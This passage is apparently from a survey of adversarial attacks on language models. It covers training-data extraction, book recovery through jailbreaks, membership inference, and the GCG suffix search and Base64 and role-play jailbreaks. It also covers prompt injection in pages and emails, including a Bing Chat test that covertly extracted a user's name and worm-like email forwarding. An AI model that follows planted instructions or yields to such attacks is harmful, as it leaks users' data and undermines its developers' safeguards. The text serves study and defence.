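Planting strings is a test for developers, because it has to happen before training. An outsider has only the finished model and doesn't know what to look for. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, from the outsider's position in a study presented at USENIX Security in 2021. They chose GPT-2 partly to limit the harm, since the model was public and its training text came from public web pages.

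The attack had two stages. They had GPT-2 write 200,000 passages in each of three ways, for instance by starting it off with a few words from the web. They then picked out the passages it seemed to know too well, using perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a model. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

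If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2.

Low perplexity alone was a poor guide to memorisation, because GPT-2 also assigned low perplexity to the numbers from 1 to 100 and to repeated phrases. The researchers therefore looked for text that GPT-2 predicted well but that a smaller model predicted poorly or an ordinary file-compression program could not shrink much. Compression helps filter out repeated phrases because they shrink easily, whereas a compression program cannot predict a stranger's phone number. Among passages that GPT-2 generated without a prompt, 9 of the 100 candidates picked by perplexity alone were memorised, compared with 59 of the 100 picked with the help of compression.

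The researchers checked 1,800 candidates by searching the web, and OpenAI compared them with the unreleased training data. Of these, 604 were memorised. Most were news headlines, error logs, software licences and similar text, but 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. In one case GPT-2 produced a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, where two of the twelve authors worked, and got this person's permission before using the example.

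The researchers called a string *k-eidetic memorised* if they could extract it and it appeared in at most $k$ training documents. They considered small values of $k$ the most worrying, as with a phone number that appears on one web page rather than a software licence that appears on thousands.

### Making ChatGPT lose its manners

Alignment training seemed to have prevented the extraction of training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried a version of the older attack on ChatGPT, and only 0.02% of its output was in passages they could match to existing web text.

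The researchers then found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly could make it stop behaving like a chatbot. After a few hundred repetitions, it often produced other text, most of it nonsense but some copied directly from the training data. The researchers suspected that the repetition affected the model much like the marker that separates documents during training, after which a model starts afresh.

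OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers compared the output with 9 terabytes of web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. They chose this length by checking news articles written after the web text was collected. Apart from quotations, these articles shared no run of more than 25 tokens with the web text, so the researchers doubled that figure to be safe.

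Nasr and colleagues spent $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 different passages of its training data, the longest over 4,000 characters. Memorised personal information appeared in 16.9% of the outputs they checked for it. They estimated that a bigger budget might yield a gigabyte of text, assuming that ChatGPT behaves like a smaller open model.

The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and then waited 90 days before publishing. This practice is customary in security but much less common at NLP venues. Others noticed the same trick in early August and posted about it, but didn't realise that the odd text was training data.

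Nasr and colleagues also showed why ordinary testing had missed the problem. They took 1,000 passages that ChatGPT had already output and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while a related model with less chatbot training completed 75%. Alignment training had evidently made ChatGPT less likely to recite the passages, but they were still stored in the model.

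### A breach, a fact about learning, or a copy

GPT-2 reproduced a phone number that its owner had posted online as a contact for a software project. Privacy researchers consider this a breach of the owner's privacy, even though the number was already public. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can violate privacy by repeating information outside its intended context.

Other researchers can treat the same output as a finding about how models learn, whether or not anyone attacks the model. The GPT-2 researchers found a memorised passage among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had released to demonstrate GPT-3, its next model. Nasr and colleagues found that larger models generally memorise more. They estimated that verbatim text takes up about 10% of the capacity of GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, and asked whether the model would be better or worse without it.

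Authors and publishers see extraction as evidence of copying. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models do not store copies of what they learn from. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) disagree about memorised text. They define a work as memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. They argue that a model that has memorised a work is itself a copy under copyright law, and that the copying happens during training, whether or not a user later tries to extract the text.

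These readings lead researchers to worry about different texts. Repetition makes memorisation more likely. A secret that appears only once is the worst case for privacy, but a model is less likely to memorise it than a bestseller that people have copied and quoted all over the web.

### Whole books from open and commercial models

Average memorisation rates are of little use in a copyright case, which concerns particular works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore measured memorisation of 200 books separately in 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. Starting every few characters in each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. A probability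 this low can still indicate memorisation, because even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. The researchers got it to produce nearly all of the Harry Potter book from only the first few words. Cooper and colleagues think the results weaken the companies' claim that models contain only statistical patterns, but also make it harder for authors to sue as a group, because a model may contain some authors' books and not others'.

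Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked the model to continue it, and then kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers jailbroke them by randomly varying the spelling and layout of the request until one version worked. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The results for the first Harry Potter book were as follows.

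| Model | Share of book recovered | Jailbreak attempts | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none needed | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none needed | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 refused to go on after the first chapter. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank them. Harry Potter was an unusually easy target, and most of their other attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book. As a check, they tried a novel that came out after the models were trained, and none of the models could continue it.

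They notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended. All four models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current products resist the attack.

### The dispute over five-word matches

In March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues published *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, for which they gave three commercial models extra training in turning plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of books that were not part of this training. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words. Training only on Haruki Murakami's novels was enough to make the models reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

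In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) accepts that the long passages are real but rejects the percentages. Liu and colleagues generated 100 versions of every excerpt and counted any run of five words that appeared anywhere in the book. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could easily match by chance. The summaries also gave the model the characters, the events and their order, so it could sometimes produce the author's wording without having memorised it. Cooper points out that in 24 of the 243 results, Liu and colleagues claim that a model memorised between 20% and 51% of a book, although no single output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was meant to reproduce.

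Liu and colleagues compared books with text generated for unrelated books, and reported that chance matches were well below their results. This comparison doesn't show how much of a book's text a model could infer from the book's own summary. The obvious check would be to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained.

Cooper helped write several of the other extraction studies and so has a stake in their 50-token standard, but Liu and colleagues' own figures support the criticism. When they trained on Murakami and tested on other authors, average coverage was 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the covered words were in passages of 50 words or more, or roughly 3% of a book. Some individual results were far higher, with GPT-4o reproducing about 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in passages of at least 50 words.

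Cooper made the objections public because prospective plaintiffs were planning to cite the study. Another objection was cost. Cooper estimated that the queries to GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500 and produced scattered fragments that nobody could put in order without owning the book. This is an argument about the threat model, namely whether anyone would bother with such an attack. It is weaker against Ahmed and colleagues' method, which extracted most of a Harry Potter book from Gemini, in order, for less than the price of a paperback.

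### What courts make of extraction

Courts may also have to consider who would go to the trouble of extracting training data. In 2025, US judges found in two cases that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, which the law allows without the owner's permission. As Ahmed and colleagues note, the judges in both cases remarked that the books' authors had not shown that the models could reproduce much of their work. A German court held that text memorised in a model and the model's output can both infringe copyright, but that ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote.

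Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that more than 100 pending lawsuits over generative AI allege infringement. They expect US courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find this unsatisfying as policy, no doubt partly because whether the same parameters count as a copy could then depend on how good the safeguards are. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases but reports having no such clients as of July 2026.

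In the New York litigation against OpenAI, Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that a model should be judged by its outputs "under realistic conditions", which would make an elaborate attack poor evidence. The Copyright Alliance (2026), in a brief supporting the plaintiffs, gives heavy weight to the knowing use of pirated books. That argument would apply even if the model couldn't reproduce any text from those books.

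### Membership inference and its faulty tests

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Many authors would be satisfied just to know whether a company used their book. The usual methods, like the GPT-2 attack, rely on a model's tendency to assign higher probability to text it was trained on.

Researchers usually score these methods by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Calculating AUC requires texts that the model was not trained on, which are hard to find for a large commercial model, so researchers often use text published after the model was trained.

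New text also differs from old text in other ways, such as its topics, names and dates. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examined six test sets assembled after the models were trained. In all six, a simple classifier could tell the two groups apart based only on which words appeared, without using the language model. A high score on such a test may therefore show only that a method can tell old text from new.

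When researchers remove these differences, most methods do badly. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons. A model trained on a passage once among trillions of words may retain little of it, and many texts outside the training data overlap heavily with texts in it. If the training data lacks a news report but includes three websites that quote it, it is unclear whether the report should count as part of the data. Rando and colleagues include this among the problems that large models have made harder to define.

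*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) extends the objection. To prove that a company trained a model on an article, an accuser has to know how often the method would wrongly accuse a company that hadn't. Estimating this rate requires a fair sample of articles that could have been in the training data but weren't, and people outside the company usually can't get one. A better method wouldn't help, because they couldn't measure its error rate either.

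Researchers also cannot correct the scores from faulty tests simply by lowering them. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compared clean and faulty versions of the same test across seven kinds of text. On web pages about mathematics, the faulty version raised the AUC of a plain perplexity method by 0.29 and lowered the compression method's AUC by 0.31.

Even a correct AUC can understate the privacy risk. Suppose a method identifies 1% of the training texts with certainty and guesses about the rest. Its AUC is $0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.505$, barely better than random guessing, yet it reveals with certainty that the texts in that 1% were used for training. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues that accuracy and AUC fail to measure the real risk, and calls for a standard test that combines several measures.

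Long verbatim extraction avoids most of these difficulties, because a model that reproduces several hundred words of a novel was almost certainly trained on them. Planted strings also avoid them, because the experimenter picks one string at random from a known list and all the others serve as a fair comparison. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the 2019 exposure formula to secret codes planted in the examples used for a model's later training. An author could hide a random string in a new book in the same way, but it is too late for books already in the training data.

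## Optimised jailbreaks and the arrival of alignment research

In late 2023, Nasr and colleagues showed that alignment training hid ChatGPT's memorised text without removing it. Earlier that year, some of the same researchers had helped to test alignment training more broadly by using a search technique from NLP to look methodically for jailbreaks. This work brought together research on making models behave as intended and research on adversarial examples, two areas that had developed largely separately.

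### Universal triggers

HotFlip and TextFooler alter one text at a time. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short string that would work on any text. If $t$ is an ordinary input, $t_{adv}$ the trigger and $\tilde{y}$ the answer the attacker wants from the model $f$, the best trigger is the one with the lowest average loss over a whole dataset $\mathcal{T}$:

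$$\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t))\right]$$

The search starts with a filler, such as "the" repeated several times, and attaches it to a batch of inputs. It uses HotFlip's gradient estimate, averaged over the batch, to find better tokens for each position, and repeats this with new batches.

Three words placed in front of film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a single word made one model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. A six-token string made a small version of GPT-2 write explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. It worked nearly as well on a version three times larger, which had not been used to find the string.

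Wallace and colleagues presented triggers as both an attack and a way to analyse models. Triggers are easy to share, since one person with access to a similar model can find one and anyone can then paste it in. Because a trigger doesn't depend on any particular input, it also shows what a model has learned in general. The word that made the sentence-pair models fail was an everyday negative word, more strongly associated with the label "contradiction" in the training data than any other word. The models had evidently learned to react to such words instead of comparing the two sentences.

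The triggers also exposed a shortcut in reading comprehension systems, which were choosing whatever looked like a name or a date. When the researchers cut every question down to its first word, such as "who" or "when", the triggers nearly always produced the planted answer. The GPT-2 trigger was gibberish and revealed much less about how the model worked.

### Weak attacks and the appearance of safety

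By 2023 the obvious target was a chatbot with alignment training. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) first tried existing NLP attacks in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* The attacks could add 30 tokens to a conversation to make the model produce a particular toxic phrase. With the tokens placed after the question, the best attack succeeded 61% of the time on LLaMA, an open model from Meta with no alignment training, and 8% of the time on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with such training.

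Alignment training therefore looked like a good defence, but the attacks might have been too weak to beat it. To find out, the researchers built test problems with known solutions. After the word "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always predicts "Obama", but an open bracket earlier in the text can make it predict a closing bracket instead. The researchers tried up to a million short token sequences in front of such words, noted which ones produced a rare continuation, and tested whether the attacks could produce the same continuation. The better attack solved 11.1% of the problems, and only 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens, so its failure against Vicuna was poor evidence that Vicuna was safe.

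Attacks through images gave clearer results than attacks through text. Altering an image's pixels worked every time on all four open models tested that accept pictures. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would succeed too. Their measure of success was crude, since they only checked whether the toxic phrase appeared. They counted one reply as toxic even though the model explained, after swearing, that it was joking.

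The paper's focus on the worst case comes from image research, but its reason for that focus is new. Some alignment researchers believe that a sufficiently advanced model could threaten humanity's survival, in which case a single failure might be disastrous. On that view, an input that defeats the model's training matters even if no real attacker would use it.

### Zou's attack as an optimisation problem

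A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, confirmed the conjecture. Carlini and Nasr were among the authors. The attack leaves the user's harmful request $x$ as it is and adds a suffix $s$. It looks for the suffix that makes the chatbot most likely to begin its reply with a target phrase $y^*$, in which it agrees to help and repeats the request. The loss is

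$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y^* \mid x, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y^*_i \mid x, s, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{i-1})$$

where $H$ is the number of tokens in the phrase. Suppose the phrase has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The whole phrase then has about a one in a thousand chance, and the loss is 6.9. Raising each probability to 0.95 makes the chance 60% and the loss 0.5.

The attack targets only the opening of the response because a model can comply with a request in many ways, and a model that has started to comply usually continues. The target phrase repeats the request because the suffix could otherwise change the subject, for example by asking for a joke, and the model would agree to that instead.

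The search is called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG:

1. Start with any 20-token suffix.
2. Use the gradient, as HotFlip does, to estimate how much each possible replacement would lower the loss. Keep the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random and run the model on each to measure the actual loss.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest loss, and go back to step 2.

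Zou and colleagues ran 500 rounds of 512 evaluations each, or 256,000 in total. This covers a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{90}$ suffixes that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows, but it is more than twice as many tests as Lowd and Meek thought reasonable for a large spam campaign. A spammer had to send his tests to someone else's filter, whereas GCG runs on a downloaded model, where nobody else can count or block the queries.

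GCG differs only slightly from an earlier method, AutoPrompt, which chooses one position before each round and tests replacements only there. With the same number of evaluations, GCG made Vicuna output an exact harmful string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

To find a suffix that works on many requests, the researchers summed the losses for 25 requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They also summed the losses for two or more models. With two models and the same settings, this can take up to 12.8 million evaluations. The result is a universal trigger for chatbots, and the amount of computation matters much less when one suffix works for every request.

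### Results on open and commercial models

A suffix optimised for Vicuna worked on 98 of 100 requests that had not been used in the search, and one optimised for Meta's Llama 2 chatbot worked on 84. Zou and colleagues then used 388 new requests to test suffixes from open models on commercial chatbots whose internals they couldn't see.

| Model | Request alone | Best single short suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
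|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

These models are long out of date, and the figures were never strictly comparable. For PaLM 2, for instance, an attack counted as successful if any of eight replies to a prompt was harmful. For GPT-4, the paper's text gives 53.6% instead of 46.9%.

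The high success rate against GPT-3.5 may be a special case, because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT and attacks tend to transfer well from a copy to the original. Claude 2 resisted far more of the attacks, though a filter on its chat page may have blocked some requests before they reached the model. The researchers got past the filter in at least one case by starting with a word game that gave the sensitive terms other names.

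Rewording requests by hand still helped the attack. One author spent up to 30 seconds on each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. More computation did not always help, because the suffixes began to transfer less well after about half of the 500 rounds.

Zou and colleagues wondered why nobody had done this earlier, since little of the method was new. They suspected that work on classifiers had held NLP researchers back by teaching them to avoid gibberish. A chatbot should refuse to help build a bomb however the user words the request, so an attack that contains gibberish still counts. Someone still has to decide whether the reply is harmful, which Ganguli's reviewers had found hard to agree on.

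### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

GCG showed that alignment training could fail but did little to explain why. In *Jailbroken*, published the same month, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations and used them to design attacks.

The first explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to avoid harm, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. One attack tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful set phrase. The model does so because the instruction looks harmless, then goes on to answer because refusals rarely follow such phrases in ordinary text. This worked on GPT-4 for 7 of 32 harmful requests, but for only 2 when the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting.

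The other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that a model learns many more skills from the web than its safety training covers. GPT-4 could read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, but had probably never been trained to refuse requests written in it. Encoding both the request and the reply worked for 11 of the 32 requests. GPT-3.5 usually couldn't understand the encoded requests, so this attack worked better on GPT-4, the more capable model, although role play worked better on GPT-3.5.

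An attack that combined several tricks worked on GPT-4 for 30 of the 32 requests. For each request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues call this an adaptive attack, although trying everything on a list takes less skill than designing an attack around a known defence. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to resist role play, and it refused even a harmless request framed that way, but other tricks still worked.

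The evidence for these explanations is indirect because the researchers couldn't see how the companies had trained the models. The categories are also broad enough to fit most jailbreaks after the fact. Zou's suffixes fit both, since they make the model begin its reply agreeably and don't resemble anything a developer would put in safety training. The comparison between the cheerful phrase and the plain greeting is better evidence because it changes only one element.

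*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the account as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for these failures as poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually. Mismatched generalisation predicts this result, but competing objectives could also explain it, since combining techniques can put more pressure on the model to comply.

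Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would solve neither problem, and might make mismatched generalisation worse by giving the models more skills for attackers to exploit. They argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode Base64, for example, won't detect a dangerous request written in it.

### Two benchmarks with the same name

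Chen and colleagues released Advbench in October 2022, and Zou and colleagues released the unrelated AdvBench nine months later.

| | Advbench (2022) | AdvBench (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Ten labelled datasets, including tweets, emails and product reviews | 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests |
| What the model does | Sorts text into two classes | Writes text |
| When the attack succeeds | The label is wrong and the message keeps its meaning | The model outputs the string or tries to carry out the request |
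| What sets the standard | The label on each text | What chatbots refuse when asked directly |

Both cover abuse and misinformation, but in 2022 the attacker had written an abusive tweet and needed to get it past software, while in 2023 the attacker wanted the software to write the abuse.

The definition of an error also changed. In the older benchmark, a tweet counted as hateful because people had labelled it so. Zou and colleagues instead chose things that most aligned models try to avoid. They say they don't want to open a debate about what chatbots should be allowed to write, and they expect that their list may have to change when developers' rules do. An attack on this benchmark therefore measures how far a model departs from its developers' intentions, which is an alignment question.

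Chen and colleagues asked what resources an attack would require and whether an ordinary troll could carry it out. They cited evidence that people who promote illicit goods online use only simple tricks. The success rate on the newer benchmark does not reflect the resources or skill an attack requires, so a suffix that took 256,000 evaluations to find counts the same as a sentence someone typed in a minute.

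### Whether a jailbreak is a security flaw

Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who jailbreaks a chatbot, from a malicious third party, who uses prompt injection against an honest user. Prompt injection is clearly a security problem, because the attacker takes control of someone else's system. A jailbreak is harder to classify, because the attacker is the customer and anyone harmed is outside the conversation.

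There is a good case that a jailbreak isn't a security flaw. The user has only broken a rule about content, and if the company dropped the rule, the flaw would disappear without any change to the software. Much of the output in these studies was also of little use to a criminal. Carlini and colleagues admit that their models produced poor advice on getting away with murder, and toxic text that anyone could find online. Gilmer and colleagues had asked security researchers to name a convincing attacker, and someone who needs a chatbot's help to write an insult is a weak example.

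A security feature can protect people other than the system's owner or user. Many colour photocopiers will not copy banknotes. Someone who defeats this check on their own copier has attacked their own machine, but the loss falls on whoever accepts the note, and few people would deny that the check is a security feature. Comment filters also protect readers from the person typing. And a jailbreak works for anyone who obtains it, as does a list of "good words" that gets spam past a shared filter.

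Two groups of researchers who published jailbreaks in 2023 treated them like security flaws. Wei and colleagues warned OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing and withheld the exact prompts for their strongest attacks. Zou and colleagues warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, but released their code. An earlier NLP paper, *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), had already likened publishing attacks to hackers exposing software bugs in public, though its own attacks were not aimed at real-world systems.

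Disclosing a software vulnerability usually leads to a fix. Zou and colleagues expected their examples to stop working but doubted whether anyone could fix the underlying problem. Their doubt makes a jailbreak look less like a bug and more like a limit of the training method, which is how alignment researchers tend to see it.

The banknote comparison seems right for output that gives a user a real ability to hurt people, but strained for most of the 2023 benchmark. Zou and colleagues thought their attack added little direct harm at the time because handmade jailbreaks were already common, but they expected the risks to grow as models began to act on their own. The security argument therefore gets stronger as models improve, even if the jailbreaks stay the same.

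### Misuse classifiers and the decision to hold back releases

If a jailbreak shows that training has failed, the developer should train the model better. A security engineer would instead assume that the model will sometimes fail and put other protections around it. The main one is a misuse classifier, a separate model that screens requests or replies and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Developers who use these classifiers are again defending a filter, as they were with spam.

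Zou and colleagues had little faith in detectors. They wrote that those meant to catch adversarial images had "universally failed", because an attacker could attack the detector and the model together. Text defences have also had serious failures, but a misuse classifier can still be worth having if it makes attacks slower and more expensive, especially when the company can also see who is attempting them.

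Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. On 30 November 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its classifiers. A passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the classifiers as "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports the pause.

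News coverage partly confused the release pause with another decision in the same essay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. CyberScoop applies the six weeks to the release, but the release pause has no set end date and depends on better classifiers.

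Anthropic has an interest in appearing careful, particularly as its shares had begun trading only eleven days earlier. But delaying products is an expensive way to appear careful, and admitting that a safeguard falls short is more informative than the usual assurance that a company has tested its model thoroughly. Anthropic still sets the standard itself, though outsiders have some chance to check it because the company has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access".

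In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a longtime critic of the AI companies, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, leaving aside their economic and social effects, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for what is coming.

Wallace and colleagues ended their 2019 paper by asking who is responsible when a model produces appalling output from a seemingly harmless input. In his essay, Amodei proposes making AI companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. Under such a rule, a company that released a powerful model while believing its misuse classifiers were below standard could struggle to put all the blame on the user who jailbroke it.

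## Prompt injection: a security analogy and its limits

Academic researchers did most of the work on optimised jailbreaks, but prompt injection got its name from software developers building products on language models, who borrowed it from web security.

### How developers named the problem

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, which OpenAI sold to developers as a service. He asked it to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the directions above and produce a mocking phrase, and GPT-3 produced the phrase. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain a trick and an instruction to translate it regardless, but GPT-3 still produced the phrase.

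The programmer Simon Willison named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) and argued that it was a security exploit as well as an amusing trick. Developers were building products by writing a fixed instruction and adding the user's text to the end, so users could write text that overrode the instruction. They could also get the model to reveal the instruction, which Willison expected some start-ups to treat as a competitive secret.

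A public example followed within days. A recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply enthusiastically to anyone who mentioned remote work. People soon got it to announce that "we will overthrow the president" if he did not support remote work.

The first proposed fixes soon failed. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks, but Brian Mastenbrook got around this almost immediately. Others proposed asking a model to check whether an injection had taken place. Marco Buono defeated this check with an injection that also told the checker to report nothing. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat many other exploits but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

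### Instructions in web pages and emails

In these early examples, the attacker typed directly into the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that the attacker doesn't need direct access to it. In what they called indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page or an email, and an assistant reads them while doing something else for its user. The attacker can make the text invisible to human visitors, and can keep it very short by only telling the model to fetch longer instructions from another site.

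Researchers tested prompt injection on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. Hidden text in a page contained instructions to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't specify which questions to ask. One of the researchers, posing as a journalist, asked about the weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the journalist's work and whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had the name, it offered a link with the name lightly scrambled in the address.

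The researchers also built mock applications that could search the web, handle email and keep notes. An email assistant read a malicious message, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them, as a computer worm would. Another application saved part of an attack in its long-term memory. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked about the previous conversation. It then read its notes and came under the attacker's control again.

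Greshake and colleagues approached prompt injection as security researchers. They sorted attacks by the harm done, such as fraud, data theft or loss of service, and expected those categories to outlast any particular technique. The attacks didn't require a search over thousands of token swaps, and the researchers pointed out that they need little technical skill, which gives criminals a practical reason to use them.

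The researchers showed that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would work. For the Bing tests, they planted the text in pages on their own computers to avoid exposing the public to it. Attacks on a code-completion tool became much less effective inside larger programs. Bing's chatbot ended the session if a user typed in a jailbreak but followed one that arrived in a web page, because its filter checked the user's input rather than the page's text.

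### What SQL injection is and how programmers stopped it

Willison took the name from SQL injection, one of the best-known flaws in web software. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a company's website lets visitors look up a staff member's phone number, and puts whatever they type between the quotation marks in this command:

```
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = '...'
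```

A visitor who types `Ann` gets Ann's number. Another visitor types `Ann' OR 'a' = 'a`, and the command becomes:

```
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = 'Ann' OR 'a' = 'a'
```

The visitor's first quotation mark ends the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since "a" always equals "a", the condition is true for everybody, and the database returns every phone number in the company.

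The usual cure is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a gap in it:

```
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = ?
```

The program passes the visitor's text separately from the query, so the database can only treat it as a name to look for. Nobody on the staff is named `Ann' OR 'a' = 'a`, so the search finds nothing. The programmer doesn't have to guess what attackers might type.

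Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already offered a version of GPT-3 with separate "instruction" and "input" slots, but injections placed in the input still worked. In April 2023, Willison added a note to his post saying that this solution looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

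A language model reads the developer's instruction, the user's request and a stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens, and it uses the whole sequence to predict what comes next. A developer can put markers around the email, but the markers are tokens too, and their effect depends on what the model learned in training. The model has no equivalent of the step in which a database determines the command before processing the visitor's text.

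A strict separation between instructions and data would not always help. A good summary of an email has to depend on what the email contains, and sometimes a user wants the assistant to do what an email asks.

### The confused deputy

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous. Its author, a technical director at the centre who signs as David C, had noticed that many security professionals thought the two problems were alike. They could then expect a fix as complete as the parameterised query, and there is a good chance that none will ever exist. David C writes that inside a model there is no data and no instruction, "only ever 'next token'".

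David C suggests a different comparison, with what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with special permissions that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. In the textbook case, a computer centre lets its compiler, the program that prepares other programs to run, write to the billing file to record charges. Users can't write to that file, but one asks the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name. The compiler overwrites the bills because it has permission to write there and doesn't check whether the user does.

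An email assistant is in much the same position. A stranger can't read someone's mail or send messages from their account, but the assistant can do both, and anyone can send it an email.

Engineers can fix the compiler by making it check the permissions of whoever supplied the file name. A language model has no dependable record of who supplied which words, so David C calls it "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do, rather than try to eliminate it. Designers should assume that an attacker can do anything the model's tools allow, and should limit those tools with ordinary software. David C likes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that reads text from some party drops to that party's privileges. An assistant that opened a stranger's email would lose access to private files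 until it finished with that email.

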